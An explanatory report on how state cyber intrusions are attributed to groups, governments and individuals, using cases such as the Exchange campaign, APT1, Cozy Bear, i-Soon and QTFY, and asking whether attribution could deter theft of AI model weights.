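# How quickly and how surely state cyber intrusions are attributed, and whether that would deter the theft of AI model weights

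## What does it mean to attribute an intrusion to a state?

Attribution means assigning responsibility for a computer intrusion. Investigators may trace an intrusion to a machine, a hacking group, a company, a person or a government, and they may identify one of these while knowing little about the others. In a state intrusion, people who work for a government, or whom a government has hired or encouraged, enter a computer system without permission.

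Governments break into computer systems for two broad purposes: to copy information, or to disrupt or destroy the systems. Some intrusions are hard to classify. EuRepoC's *Glossary*, a list of terms from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, includes intruders who take control of a system and then do nothing, keeping their access for later. Copying can be harder to detect than sabotage, because the victim still has the data and a careful spy may leave no sign of the intrusion. Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an essay for Stanford's Hoover Institution, points out that investigations usually begin because a computer behaves abnormally, and that nobody investigates without some clue.

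Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. A state might steal the weights of a leading model to gain its abilities without doing the research and computing needed to develop it.

### The layers of attribution

Lin separates three answers to the question of who carried out an intrusion: the machine, the person at the keyboard, and the party ultimately responsible. In practice, investigators often also identify the activity cluster (a set of intrusions that analysts judge to share an operator) and the organisation that employs the hackers. A campaign from early 2021 illustrates all five. Intruders broke into tens of thousands of computers and networks through Microsoft Exchange Server, email software that many organisations run on their own machines. They got in with stolen passwords or previously unknown flaws in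 the software, installed a "web shell" (a small program for controlling a server remotely), and took data out.

To find the machine an intrusion came from, investigators need server logs, internet addresses and hosting companies' records. Microsoft's *New nation-state cyberattacks* (2021) described a group based in China that worked mainly from rented servers in the United States, so these records led to the wrong country. Each relay an attacker uses adds another search, and often another legal obstacle. In a scenario from Lin, a man in Greece attacks a Defense Department computer in San Francisco through an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas. Investigators would need her internet provider's records, which the provider may have kept only briefly, and then the help of the Greek authorities.

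Correctly tracing an attack to a machine may do little to establish whether a state was responsible. In 2007, attackers flooded Estonian websites with traffic, and the country's prime minister traced some of it to servers of Russian state authorities. But the defence minister later conceded that the evidence of a governmental role was insufficient (Eichensehr, 2020, *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*).

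Analysts form the cluster by grouping intrusions that resemble each other. Microsoft's *HAFNIUM targeting Exchange Servers with 0-day exploits* (2021) identified the Exchange intruders as Hafnium by their choice of victims and their tactics and procedures. Such a label does not identify anyone the police could arrest. It can also be wrong, because hacking groups borrow each other's tools, use public ones, and sometimes occupy the same victim's network at the same time. On the day it disclosed the Exchange flaws, Microsoft warned that other states and criminals would rush to attack unpatched servers. Once they did, a break-in through these flaws no longer pointed to Hafnium in particular. Some companies therefore delay naming a group. Hilt's *Threat Attribution Framework* describes a temporary stage that the security firm Trend Micro places between grouping intrusions and giving the group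 a final name.

The organisation and the people became public only years later. According to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, a press release of April 2026, Xu Zewei carried out some of the Exchange intrusions with Zhang Yu while working for Shanghai Powerock Network. The evidence here concerns employment and private messages more than malware. For instance, prosecutors allege that in February 2020 Xu told an officer of the Shanghai State Security Bureau that he had broken into a Texas university's network, and that three days later the officer directed him to the mailboxes of particular COVID-19 researchers.

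Investigators who identify the company behind an intrusion may still not know who its customer was. The Justice Department describes Chinese contractors who break into many systems, sell what they can to the government and sell the rest to others. Investigators may also trace an intrusion to an account without knowing who used it, since someone else may have stolen the login. Lin compares this to a car that has killed a pedestrian, where the owner was not necessarily the driver.

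What remains is the state's own part. Following the security scholar Jason Healey, Lin sets out a ladder of involvement. A government may:

- forbid hacking but be unable to stop it
- tolerate it
- encourage it
- direct it
- conduct it with its own forces

Prosecutors place the Exchange intrusions on the "direct" rung because they say officers of the Shanghai bureau of China's Ministry of State Security supervised the work. But the White House's *The United States, Joined by Allies and Partners, Attributes Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021) also alleges that hackers with a history of working for the ministry ran extortion schemes for their own profit. The same hacker could therefore carry out one intrusion for the state and the next for personal gain. How involved a government must be before others hold it responsible is a political and legal question, and Lin argues that technical evidence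 cannot answer it.

### Technical, political and legal attribution

*European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC)*, a project page of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), describes a research database of more than 4,000 incidents. The database's researchers distinguish between technical, political and legal attribution. Technical attribution relies on forensic traces, which may show how an intrusion worked without showing who was behind it. In political attribution, policymakers publicly name the actor they hold responsible, after weighing the possible consequences of the accusation. Legal attribution assigns responsibility for breaking national or international law, for example through an indictment.

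EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker* divides political attributions into official statements and unofficial ones, such as leaks to the press, and adds self-attribution, in which hackers claim responsibility. According to the tracker, official political statements usually come with less evidence than technical or legal attributions.

The Exchange campaign received all three kinds of attribution. Microsoft made the technical attribution in its reports of 2 March 2021. The White House made the political one on 19 July, when it blamed hackers affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. The legal attribution came with the charges against Xu and Zhang.

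Governments made different claims about the same intrusion. Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand echoed the American finding, according to The China Project's *U.S. and allies accuse China of ‘malicious cyber activity’*, whereas NATO only "acknowledged" its members' statements. The European Union said that the activity came "from the territory of China" but did not say who ordered it, in a declaration that the Norwegian Foreign Ministry's *EU-erklæring om Kina* (2021) reproduces. Elcano Royal Institute (2021) does not count such declarations as public attribution, because the EU has no mechanism for attributing collectively; member states are reluctant to share secret intelligence with 26 other governments and want to keep control of their own foreign policy. Global Times' *Politicization and stigmatization won't solve cyber security concerns* (2021) reported that China's diplomatic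 missions called even the EU's accusation groundless.

### Who attributes, and what they can see

Victims see little beyond their own networks, while security companies see more, but unevenly. *‘Unpacking’ technical attribution and challenges for ensuring stability in cyberspace*, published on Securelist, the research site of the security firm Kaspersky, explains that incident responders know only the cases they are called to, and that software vendors receive limited data from their customers. Private firms also generally lack the power to trace payments for a server. They fill some of the gaps by sharing information. In the Exchange case, two smaller firms, Volexity and Dubex, alerted Microsoft to parts of the activity.

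Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, recruit informants and place monitoring tools in an adversary's networks before an attack. These sources can reveal intentions and orders, which malware rarely does. Agencies least want to expose these sources, and Securelist notes that a government would sometimes rather make no public accusation than disclose them. The capability also varies among states, and the EU depends heavily on intelligence from the United States and Britain, according to SWP. *Stateless Attribution*, a RAND Corporation study by Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues (2017), points out that a global technology company may see more than a government with a weak intelligence service.

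Prosecutors can seize devices, compel companies to hand over records, and ask foreign police to make an arrest. Research groups such as Citizen Lab in Toronto have no such powers, but they can examine the devices of activists and journalists who come to them for help.

Where these investigators are based affects which attributions become public. American companies and agencies make the most attributions in EuRepoC's records. Within the European Union, the most come from Slovakia, because one large security company is based there.

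### Confidence and proof

Analysts usually rate their confidence in a judgement as low, moderate or high. In intelligence work, the rating describes how well the evidence supports the judgement, and even a high-confidence judgement can be wrong. *From Chatter to Chain of Custody*, a guide by the security company Qintel, bases the ratings on the quality of the evidence and on its breadth, meaning several independent sources instead of one fragile trace. Davis and colleagues reviewed notable attacks and found no universal measure of confidence, so two organisations that both report "high confidence" may have applied different tests.

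They may also be talking about different layers. In March 2021, Microsoft said with high confidence that the Exchange intruders were Hafnium, a cluster it had defined itself. In July, the White House used almost the same phrase to accuse hackers tied to a named ministry, which is a much larger claim.

An attribution made with "high confidence" can still leave room for doubt. In 2013 the security company Mandiant concluded with high confidence that a group it called APT1 belonged to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. As Lin recounts, Mandiant did not rule out that a secret, well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers was doing the same kind of work just outside the unit's gates, though few readers will find that likely.

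Criminal courts apply fixed evidentiary standards. An American grand jury can indict on probable cause, a fairly low standard, while a conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, on evidence that the defence can challenge. An intelligence judgement faces no such challenge and may rest on intercepts that no court will ever see. International law sets no clear standard for the evidence that one state must show when it accuses another. Eichensehr proposes that accusing states should have to publish enough evidence for others to check their claims. This proposal conflicts with the position of the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands.

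An indictment is therefore still an accusation, however detailed. Xu's extradition from Italy in April 2026 was a rare case of a Chinese hacker appearing before an American court, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026). Prosecutors never have to prove most such charges.

### The timeline of an attribution

Five points in time matter for judging how quickly attribution works.

| Point | What happens | In the Exchange campaign |
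|---|---|---|
| First access | The intruder gets in | From late 2020, according to prosecutors |
| Discovery | The victim, or someone else, notices | Early January 2021, when Volexity spotted the activity |
| Private identification | Investigators conclude who did it but do not say so | Date unknown for the ministry; by November 2023 for Xu |
| Public attribution | A company, government or court document names the party | Microsoft on 2 March 2021; the US government on 19 July 2021 |
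| Response | Governments act against the party | Diplomatic protest by July 2021; Xu's arrest in 2025 |

Dwell time is the time from the intruder's first access to the victim's discovery of the intrusion, and attribution lag is the time from that discovery to the first formal public attribution by a government. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft warns that Chinese hackers are targeting vulnerabilities in Exchange Server* (2021) dates Volexity's sighting of the Exchange campaign to early January. Counting from then, the attribution lag was about six and a half months. Microsoft's report in March does not count as the first attribution because Microsoft is not a government.

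A campaign of this size has no single dwell time, since each victim either discovered the intrusion separately or failed to discover it. At the end of March 2021, four weeks after Microsoft's public warning, hundreds of web shells remained on American servers, and in April the Justice Department announced a court-authorised operation to deal with them.

Published averages of the time to attribution often use other definitions. EuRepoC counts from the start of an incident, so its average includes the time before the intrusion was detected. It also counts company reports and hackers' own claims as well as government statements.

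The date of private identification is the hardest for outsiders to establish. A grand jury indicted Xu in November 2023, but the Justice Department unsealed the charges only after Italian police had arrested him in Milan. For about 20 months, American prosecutors had identified him but kept that from the public and, as far as they could, from him.

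## How do investigators link an intrusion to a known hacking group?

Investigators compare the traces of a new intrusion with their records of earlier ones. A match is strong evidence only if coincidence, shared tools and forgery are unlikely to explain it. Investigators preserve the evidence, extract indicators, group related activity, compare it with known clusters, test rival explanations and assign a confidence level. They return to earlier steps whenever a new clue turns up. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, report that all the analysts they consulted distrusted fixed checklists.

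### Collecting and grouping the traces

A computer's working memory may hold commands the intruders typed or programs they never saved to disk, but its contents are lost when the machine shuts down. Responders therefore copy the memory before they restart anything, and then copy the disks and logs. Some intruders alter the timestamps in logs, so the logs may be unreliable. Even so, according to Securelist, it is almost impossible to erase every trace, because some records are kept outside the victim's network, for instance by an internet provider.

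Analysts search these copies for indicators of compromise. These are signs of an intrusion that they can look for elsewhere. The simplest are internet addresses and domain names. Another is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, which is always the same for identical files. A behavioural indicator describes a pattern, such as repeated deceptive emails to junior staff followed by remote connections to other computers on the network.

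Investigators most commonly organise the search with the Diamond Model, set out in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013), a US Department of Defense report. The model breaks an intrusion into events, in each of which an adversary uses a capability (a tool or technique) over some infrastructure against a victim. These four elements are the corners of a diamond, and analysts "pivot" along the lines connecting them, using what they know to find what they do not. For example, an analyst who finds a domain name inside malware on a victim's computer can search the network's logs for other computers that contacted that domain, and so discover more victims. The domain's registration record may also offer a clue to the adversary, who is usually the last of the four to be identified. Each entry has its own confidence value, so analysts can record that they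 are sure about the malware but only guessing who sent it.

Before grouping events, analysts decide what question the grouping should answer, such as who developed the malware or who carried out the intrusion. These questions need different features because events that share a malware developer may not share an operator. Analysts then choose the features, give each a weight, and sort the events. In an example from Caltagirone and colleagues, the rule joins two intrusions only if they share a three-step procedure, an internet address, and a malware hash. It sorts 17 events and event chains into three groups and leaves three items ungrouped.

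Analysts are often wise to leave items out of a group. If they add an unrelated intrusion, its features become part of the group's profile and lead them to add more unrelated intrusions. Securelist warns that assigning a tool to the wrong group can mislead the whole industry for years.

### What each kind of evidence is worth

Analysts look for reused code by taking malware apart and comparing its functions with a library of known samples. Shared code can be strong evidence of a link if it is rare. Researchers concluded that Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the spying program Duqu had the same makers because they shared important modules that were not widely available. The security company Symantec found that Duqu's makers had Stuxnet's source code, the version that programmers write and edit. Source code is hard to get, whereas anyone with a sample of the finished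 program can copy pieces of it.

According to Securelist, code is weaker evidence than it used to be because more groups use public tools or share their own. The security company FireEye described a "digital quartermaster" that supplied the same software to several groups. In such a case, the shared code identifies the supplier but not the group that carried out the intrusion.

**Compiler traces.** A compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can run. It may record the time of compilation and the project's folder in the finished file. Analysts can read these details from the file, but the programmer can easily change them. The makers of Olympic Destroyer, malware that hit the 2018 Winter Olympics, forged a compiler trace to imitate another group.

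Investigators look for clues to the hackers' language and working hours. Kaspersky's researchers found Spanish slang in the file names and encryption keys of the malware Careto, along with Spanish language settings, although most of its servers were outside Spanish-speaking countries. Investigators infer working hours from server logs and the times when malware was compiled. In 2014, American prosecutors pointed out that five Chinese army officers had switched off their command infrastructure at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, in line with business hours in Shanghai. Rid and Buchanan consider both kinds of clue easy to fake. Even genuine working hours only suggest a time zone, and Shanghai shares its own with Taipei, Singapore and Perth.

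**Command infrastructure.** If two intrusions use the same server at the same time, one group may well be behind both. Analysts find such links in domain registrations, records of which domain pointed to which address, and security certificates. A group's habits, such as preferring one reseller or configuring servers in an unusual way, can also link intrusions, and sometimes help analysts find its servers before it uses them. A single shared address is weak evidence, because hosting companies rent the same address to many customers in turn.

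**Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs).** Large groups need routines so that one operator can take over from another. Investigators who recover the commands an intruder ran may recognise the order in which a group gathers information from a newly compromised machine. But many groups work in similar ways. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025) report that threat analysts interviewed in earlier studies often found TTPs generic and inconsistent, so the three researchers searched for behaviours, or pairs and triplets of behaviours, that only one group uses. Imitating a whole routine takes more discipline than copying a file, though AI agents could make it easier.

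**Choice of victims.** The intruders' choice of victims and what they searched for suggest what they wanted. Malware from an operation revealed in 2014 contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which a thief looking for credit card numbers would have no reason to use. Spies can add decoy victims, but they still have to break into the real target. However, several governments may want the same secrets, and intruders may attack one victim to reach another. In 2011, intruders broke into the security firm RSA and reportedly used what they stole to enter the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin.

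**Operators' mistakes** can reveal more than any other trace. Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacking collective Anonymous, once exposed his real internet address by forgetting to turn on the anonymising service Tor before joining a chat system that the FBI had compromised. Smaller slips, such as a developer's nickname left in a file or the same typing errors in commands, can link one intrusion to another. But investigators cannot count on finding a mistake, and a careful intruder could plant one.

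### Testing rival explanations

An intrusion may match a known cluster because the same group has returned, or because a different group bought from the same supplier, copied published malware or planted false clues. Two groups may also have been in the network at once and left mixed traces.

According to Hilt, Trend Micro's analysts build the strongest alternative explanation they can, and they do not raise their confidence if the evidence cannot rule it out. Caltagirone and colleagues ask analysts to record guesses separately from facts and to check what would have to be true for each guess to hold. In one of their examples, an intruder sends a convincing email to a particular executive, but none of the intruder's known earlier steps could have revealed that executive's address and role. The analysts infer that the intruder obtained them in a step not yet found, and search the computers'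 logs for it.

Rid and Buchanan's Q Model divides the questions behind attribution into three layers. On the tactical layer, forensic specialists ask how the intrusion worked. On the operational layer, analysts combine the specialists' answers with other intelligence and political context to assess what kind of operation it was and what kind of attacker could have prepared it. On the strategic layer, senior analysts and officials ask who was responsible and why. In the model, attribution also includes communicating the answer.

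Uncertainty usually grows from one layer to the next. Information also flows downwards. For example, a tip from an informant may help the forensic team decide where to look. In the model, senior officials are responsible for challenging the conclusion, if necessary by having a second team repeat the analysis.

Such challenges matter most when the first answer is the one people expected. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco to a few Saudi Shia activists. Officials who already distrust Shia activists might assume that Iran gave the orders, even though no evidence connects the activists to Iran.

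### How companies score evidence and name groups

Security companies have tried to make these judgements less dependent on individual analysts. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, uses three levels of identification. Analysts can form an activity cluster from two or more related events, for example when two banks receive the same malicious file. To turn a cluster into a temporary group, they must be confident that a single actor is behind it, and they normally observe it for at least six months. A permanent name requires high confidence and several pieces of evidence at each corner of the diamond. A review board discusses the findings before a cluster or group moves up a level.

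Each piece of evidence gets a letter from A to F for the reliability of its source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information, with 1 meaning that independent sources confirm it. Records from the company's own sensors start at A. An internet address starts at 4, "doubtfully true", because it may serve many unrelated users. An analyst can improve that score, for instance if the address is written into the malware and the malware is actively contacting it. Trend Micro uses the same scales but, according to Hilt, keeps its scores fixed, so a single address always gets D4 and a custom-built malware loader always gets A2. Fixing the scores stops analysts from adjusting them to suit a favoured theory, but it also prevents an unusually informative address from counting for more.

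Linking malware to a group this cautiously can take years. Unit 42 reported discovering the Bookworm malware in 2015, connected the activity to a group it calls Stately Taurus in 2023, and didn't finish linking the malware to the group until 2025.

Other companies may track the same intruders under different names. A white paper by the security company DomainTools describes these names as placeholders that reflect a company's evidence and how the company connected it. Suppose one company has investigated intrusions 1 to 6 and another 4 to 10. Their clusters overlap, but neither company can tell from its own data whether all ten belong together. If they adopted one name, they would be claiming that all ten do, which neither had checked. Companies also cluster in different ways, and Data Centre Solutions' *Understanding threat attribution in cybersecurity* calls complete alignment neither realistic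 nor necessary. Separate names confuse readers, but they preserve a useful check. Two companies that reach similar clusters from different data confirm each other's findings, which they could not do if one had simply borrowed the other's label.

### Combining clues without counting them twice

A good score means that analysts can trust an observation, but the observation may not distinguish one group from another. For example, reliable logs may prove that the intruders used a free tool, but dozens of groups may use it. How strongly a clue points to group A depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the clue if group A was responsible, divided by the probability of seeing it if someone else was. If a trace appears in half of group A's intrusions and in a tenth of everyone else's, its ratio is 5.

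Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

*odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio*

Suppose an analyst gives group A a 20% chance of being responsible, or odds of 1 to 4. She then finds three clues with ratios of 4, 3 and 5.

| Evidence counted | Odds for group A | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
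| First clue (ratio 4) | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| First and second clues (ratio 3) | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| All three clues (ratio 5), if independent | 15 to 1 | 94% |
| All three clues counted once, at 5 | 5 to 4 | 56% |

The last row applies when the clues have a common origin. For example, if an unusual encryption routine, a foreign-language error message and a programmer's folder name all sit in one piece of code that an intruder copied from group A's malware, they amount to one clue. An analyst who multiplies them as if they were independent will be nearly certain that group A was responsible, when she should consider it only slightly more likely than not.

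The starting estimate also matters. An analyst who began at 5% would reach only 76% with the same three independent clues. Ratios also change over time, because others can copy a group's distinctive trace once a company publishes it. If the trace then turns up in a quarter of everyone else's intrusions instead of a tenth, its ratio falls from 5 to 2.

Nobody knows these ratios precisely in real cases. Rid and Buchanan warn that mathematics can hide a lack of insight, and they suspect that even the Diamond Model's notation implies too much precision. That is a good reason not to publish "94%" as a finding. Analysts who use only words can still double-count evidence, and the mistake is then harder to notice.

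### What automated attribution achieves

Some researchers report very high accuracy for software that links intrusions to hacking groups. Kanwal, Noor and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Threat Hunting*, trained software on written threat reports and identified the responsible group with 95.35% accuracy. But human analysts had already selected and interpreted the evidence in those reports. Kanwal, Noor and colleagues also note that two earlier systems, with accuracies of 86.5% and 95.28%, had been tested on only 12 and 10 groups, respectively.

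Testing attribution software on a small set of known groups can overstate its accuracy, because real investigators also encounter groups that the software has never seen. Williams, Sobey and Karafili (2026), in *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience*, tested this with about 3,600 malware samples from 12 groups. They trained a conventional classifier, which must assign every sample to a group it knows. Its precision, the share of its attributions that were correct, was 91%. When they removed one group at a time from the training data but kept its samples in the test, average precision fell to 78%. With Gorgon Group left out, which analysts suspect is based in Pakistan, the classifier assigned many of that group's samples to APT28 or APT29, which analysts associate with Russia. Such an error could lead an investigator to suspect the wrong country.

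Williams and colleagues' own method trains a separate classifier for each group, ranks the classifiers by past performance, and assigns a sample to the group of the first classifier that matches it. If none matches, the sample goes to a human analyst. For the hardest test, they combined two malware collections covering 72 groups and trained on only 12 of them, so that 87% of the test samples came from the 60 unknown groups. The method left 94% of those samples unattributed. It named a group for 70% of the samples from known groups, and the reported precision was 92%.

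In 1,000 samples with these proportions, 870 would come from unknown groups, and the method would wrongly assign about 52 of them to a known one. It would correctly identify about 90 of the 130 samples from known groups. When it named a group, it would therefore be right only about 63% of the time. Even a low error rate produces many false attributions when most of the malware comes from groups outside the training data. The reported precision is apparently higher because it is a weighted average that treats correct refusals to name a group as a separate category.

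When Williams and colleagues left Gorgon Group's samples out of the training data for the smaller collection, the cautious method still rejected only 53% of them and assigned many of the others to APT28.

In *ARCANE*, Weinberg (2026) tested whether evidence from many campaigns could identify an attacker whom one campaign could not. The evidence came from simulated beacons, tracking devices hidden in decoy documents that report back when a thief opens them. Weinberg modelled eight state hacking groups from four countries and gave each 12 campaigns over 18 months, 96 in all. Weinberg's software reduced each campaign to 24 features, such as time zone, tools and use of anonymising services. It compared these with the features of earlier campaigns, giving older ones less weight, and updated its estimate for each group with Bayes' rule.

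ARCANE named the right group 30.7% of the time. A simpler method, which compared each campaign separately with an average profile of each group, was right 43.2% of the time, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. ARCANE's average confidence was 0.137, well below the 0.85 that Weinberg required for a high-confidence attribution. With eight equally likely suspects, each starts with a probability of 0.125, so the evidence raised ARCANE's confidence only slightly.

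This was because the simulated groups looked too much alike. On a scale where 1 means identical, two campaigns by the same group had an average similarity of 0.848, and two campaigns by different groups had 0.802. A clue that fits every suspect about equally well has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and multiplying many such ratios does little to single out a suspect. Weinberg found that more past campaigns did not reliably improve accuracy. Accuracy also stayed between 20.6% and 25.2% however hard the groups tried to hide. Skilled groups already took similar precautions, which made them resemble one another.

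These results depend on the profiles that Weinberg gave the simulated groups, and real groups may differ more from one another. The software also lacked much of the evidence that human investigators use, including the intruders' code, the industries they targeted and the servers that connected one campaign to another. Weinberg proposes adding the victims' industries, the links between servers and a fuller record of working patterns, but has not yet tested whether the software could then tell the groups apart.

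## How is a hacking group tied to a government, a unit or a person?

Investigators may be certain that one group carried out ten intrusions and still not know who pays its members. Malware, servers and working habits show how a group operates, but an army unit, a contractor and a criminal gang can all operate in much the same way. The victim's computers rarely hold traces of the employer, since a hacker may get orders in a meeting and a salary through a bank.

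### Evidence from outside the victim's network

Intercepted messages and informants can reveal who gave the orders, but an intelligence agency has to know whose messages to collect, and informants can lie or repeat gossip. An agency that breaks into the hackers' computers can watch them carry out an intrusion.

Leaked files may name customers and prices, although the leaker may have removed or altered some of the files. Police who seize a server may find logs, stolen files and the names of other victims. Payment and registration records can link websites and servers that hackers tried to keep separate. In the Democratic National Committee case, American prosecutors traced the payments for a leak website and a rented server to the same cryptocurrency account. Hackers can register under false names, but they usually need a working email address or phone number, and they sometimes reuse one.

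### APT1: from a Shanghai network to named officers

In January 2010, Mandiant wrote that the Chinese government might be authorising intrusions like these, but that there was no way to determine the extent of its involvement. Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) named an army unit and relied entirely on unclassified evidence.

Mandiant began with the group's location. Over two years it saw the intruders log in to their command infrastructure 1,905 times with Remote Desktop, a program for controlling a computer remotely. Of the 832 internet addresses they used, 817 were in China. In 97% of the sessions the keyboard was set to simplified Chinese, a setting that the program copies from the user's own computer. The intruders also used a tool for relaying traffic, and 613 of the 614 addresses behind it belonged to four networks in Shanghai. Someone else could have routed traffic through Shanghai to frame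 China, but they would have had to do so almost every time.

Two of the four networks served the Pudong New Area, where Unit 61398 has its headquarters. Mandiant found that the unit recruited people with English and computer security skills, and 87% of the group's 141 known victims were headquartered in countries where English is the native language. The unit had a 12-storey building with room for about 2,000 people. In a memo that Mandiant found online, managers at state-owned China Telecom discussed giving the unit fibre-optic connections for national defence. They identified it as the Second Bureau of the army's Third Department, which handles signals intelligence.

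Mandiant therefore linked the group to the unit by matching their location, size, skills and likely mission. It had no order from a commander and no stolen file from inside the building. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Massive cyberattacks from China*, Joe Stewart, who tracked Chinese hacking groups for Dell SecureWorks, considered the circumstantial case strong but was not entirely convinced.

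Mandiant identified individual operators through their carelessness. One, who called himself UglyGorilla, asked on a Chinese military web forum in January 2004 whether China had "cyber troops", and gave his name as "JackWang". That October, someone used the email address from his forum account to register hugesoft.org, a domain that the group was still using in 2013. In 2007 he signed a piece of malware with his nickname. In 2011 Anonymous published the user accounts of a security research site, which showed that he had registered there with the same email address from one of the Shanghai networks.

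The full name came from a Chinese site for software developers, where a user called "uglygorilla" had registered as Wang Dong. This was the weakest link, because Mandiant connected that account to the others by nickname, not email address.

Mandiant watched another operator, DOTA, create a Gmail account from a hijacked computer. Google sent a verification code to a Shanghai mobile number and he typed it in within seconds, so he probably had the phone with him. He often used the password "2j3c1k", which Mandiant took as shorthand for a bureau, division and section in the Chinese army's general staff. Chinese censorship made Facebook and Twitter hard to reach from home, so some of the hackers logged in to their accounts from the servers they used for intrusions, which also helped the investigators.

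In May 2014, the U.S. Department of Justice (2014) announced charges against five officers of Unit 61398. The indictment listed UglyGorilla as an alias of one of them, Wang Dong. Prosecutors also linked individual officers to specific thefts. For instance, they alleged that Sun Kailiang sent deceptive emails to U.S. Steel employees shortly before a ruling in a trade dispute with Chinese steel companies, and that Wang stole a list of the company's computers three days later.

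Prosecutors also alleged that the unit had assigned another officer, Huang Zhenyu, to do programming for a Chinese state-owned company, including work on a "secret" database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries. Mandiant had been unable to see the unit's instructions to its staff. Prosecutors did not explain in their announcement how they knew about this assignment, and none of the five defendants has stood trial.

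### Cozy Bear: watching the hackers at work

The targets and methods of the hacking group Cozy Bear, also known as APT29, pointed to Russia but not to a particular Russian agency. In 2016 the security company CrowdStrike, which had found Cozy Bear in the Democratic National Committee's network, thought the group might work for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

The Dutch intelligence service AIVD reportedly had more direct evidence by then. In January 2018 Huib Modderkolk of *de Volkskrant*, relying on American and Dutch sources, reported that Dutch government hackers had entered the group's network in summer 2014. The group worked in a university building near Red Square in Moscow. From inside the network, the Dutch could watch the group launch intrusions, so they did not need to infer its responsibility from similar malware.

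They still had to find out who employed the hackers. According to Modderkolk, they took control of a security camera in the corridor outside the group's room and compared visitors' faces with pictures of known Russian spies. They concluded that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, ran the group. They also used their access to warn the Americans in November 2014 that the group was attacking the State Department.

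The public has to take much of this on trust, because the sources were anonymous and the AIVD has published neither the pictures nor its records of the intrusions. In April 2021 the White House formally identified Cozy Bear as the SVR. This agrees with the Dutch conclusion but may not independently confirm it, since the Dutch had shared their intelligence with the United States.

### i-Soon: a contractor's files

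The Chinese company i-Soon sold hacking services to government agencies. In February 2024 someone posted hundreds of its internal files on the software-sharing site GitHub, including contracts, product manuals and employees' chats. Two employees told the Associated Press that the company and the Chinese police were investigating the leak, which suggested that the files were genuine.

Outside investigators had previously worked from the victims towards an unknown employer, but the leak let them start with the employer. Unit 42 found internet addresses in the files that matched those from earlier campaigns. One belonged to Poison Carp, a cluster that Citizen Lab had described in 2019 after intrusions against Tibetan groups. The contracts named police and state security offices as customers, but investigators cannot tell from a contract for a hacking tool whom the customer later used it against.

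In March 2025 the Justice Department unsealed charges against eight i-Soon employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Prosecutors alleged that the company had worked with at least 43 offices of the police and state security ministries, and had billed them $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. They said agencies had requested some of the intrusions, while i-Soon had carried out others on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer.

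### QTFY: a company with government clients

One of i-Soon's customers, a state security unit in Guangxi Province, also did business with Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, a company founded in 2018. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory by the FBI, the NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force, reports this connection and attributes the hacking group QTFY to the company.

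QTFY built two main products. QScan searches the internet for vulnerable machines and can attack them with a library of more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of known flaws). QTRouter is a relay network that hides where an intruder's traffic comes from. It combines hijacked household and office devices with rented servers and commercial services, so an intruder in China can appear to connect from the victim's neighbourhood.

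The agencies' timeline begins in May 2018, when QTFY scanned the US Department of Energy and failed to get in. In May 2024 the group stole data from more than 300 organisations around the world, including American defence contractors and universities. That September it used previously unknown flaws to attack three Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. The American government named the group and the company on 26 August 2026, more than eight years after the first scan and 23 months after the laboratory intrusions.

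Damon Rouse of the network company Lumen told The Hacker News (2026) that he had tracked the group for more than 18 months, and Lumen had worked with the FBI on the case for about a year.

The published records suggest how investigators could have connected the group to the company. One of the group's domains was xinjiuwei.net, and others contained "qt". Victims' complaints in 2019 and 2020 had reached a Gmail account whose name began with "qtfy". A forger could easily have planted these clues but would have had to maintain them for years. The agencies also examined the identifying text that software sends when it connects to a server. Distinctive text from Chinese addresses indicated to the agencies that QTRouter's users included QTFY's own staff and government personnel in several parts of China.

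The FBI, NSA and CNMF list two state security units among the company's business relationships and report that some QTFY members previously served in the Chinese military. But the list also includes a provincial environmental construction office, so a "business relationship" alone does not show that an organisation bought hacking services. *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve* (Greig, 2026) reports that the Justice Department went further in a sworn affidavit to the court, describing the Ministry of State Security and the army as the platforms' main users.

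On the day of the announcement, the FBI seized internet domains that QTFY had written into both products, which stopped the products working. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms Operated and Used by China State-Sponsored* (2026) named the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA among the group's "victims". Two days later the department changed the word to "targets". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later* that the affidavit had not claimed that the hackers breached all of them. The mistake shows that officials may claim more in a press release than investigators have sworn to in court, though it did not concern the culprit's identity.

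### Contractors and the legal test

If the charges are true, the men behind APT1 were serving officers, while the hackers at i-Soon and in QTFY worked for companies. This difference changes what an accuser has to prove under international law. The usual starting point is the articles on state responsibility that the United Nations' International Law Commission completed in 2001.

| Who carried out the intrusion | When the state is responsible |
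|---|---|
| Soldiers or officials | When they act in their official capacity, even if they exceed their orders |
| A company to which national law gives governmental powers | When it uses those powers |
| Any other company or person | When they act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control |
| Anyone, if the state endorses the act afterwards | When the state acknowledges the act and adopts it as its own |

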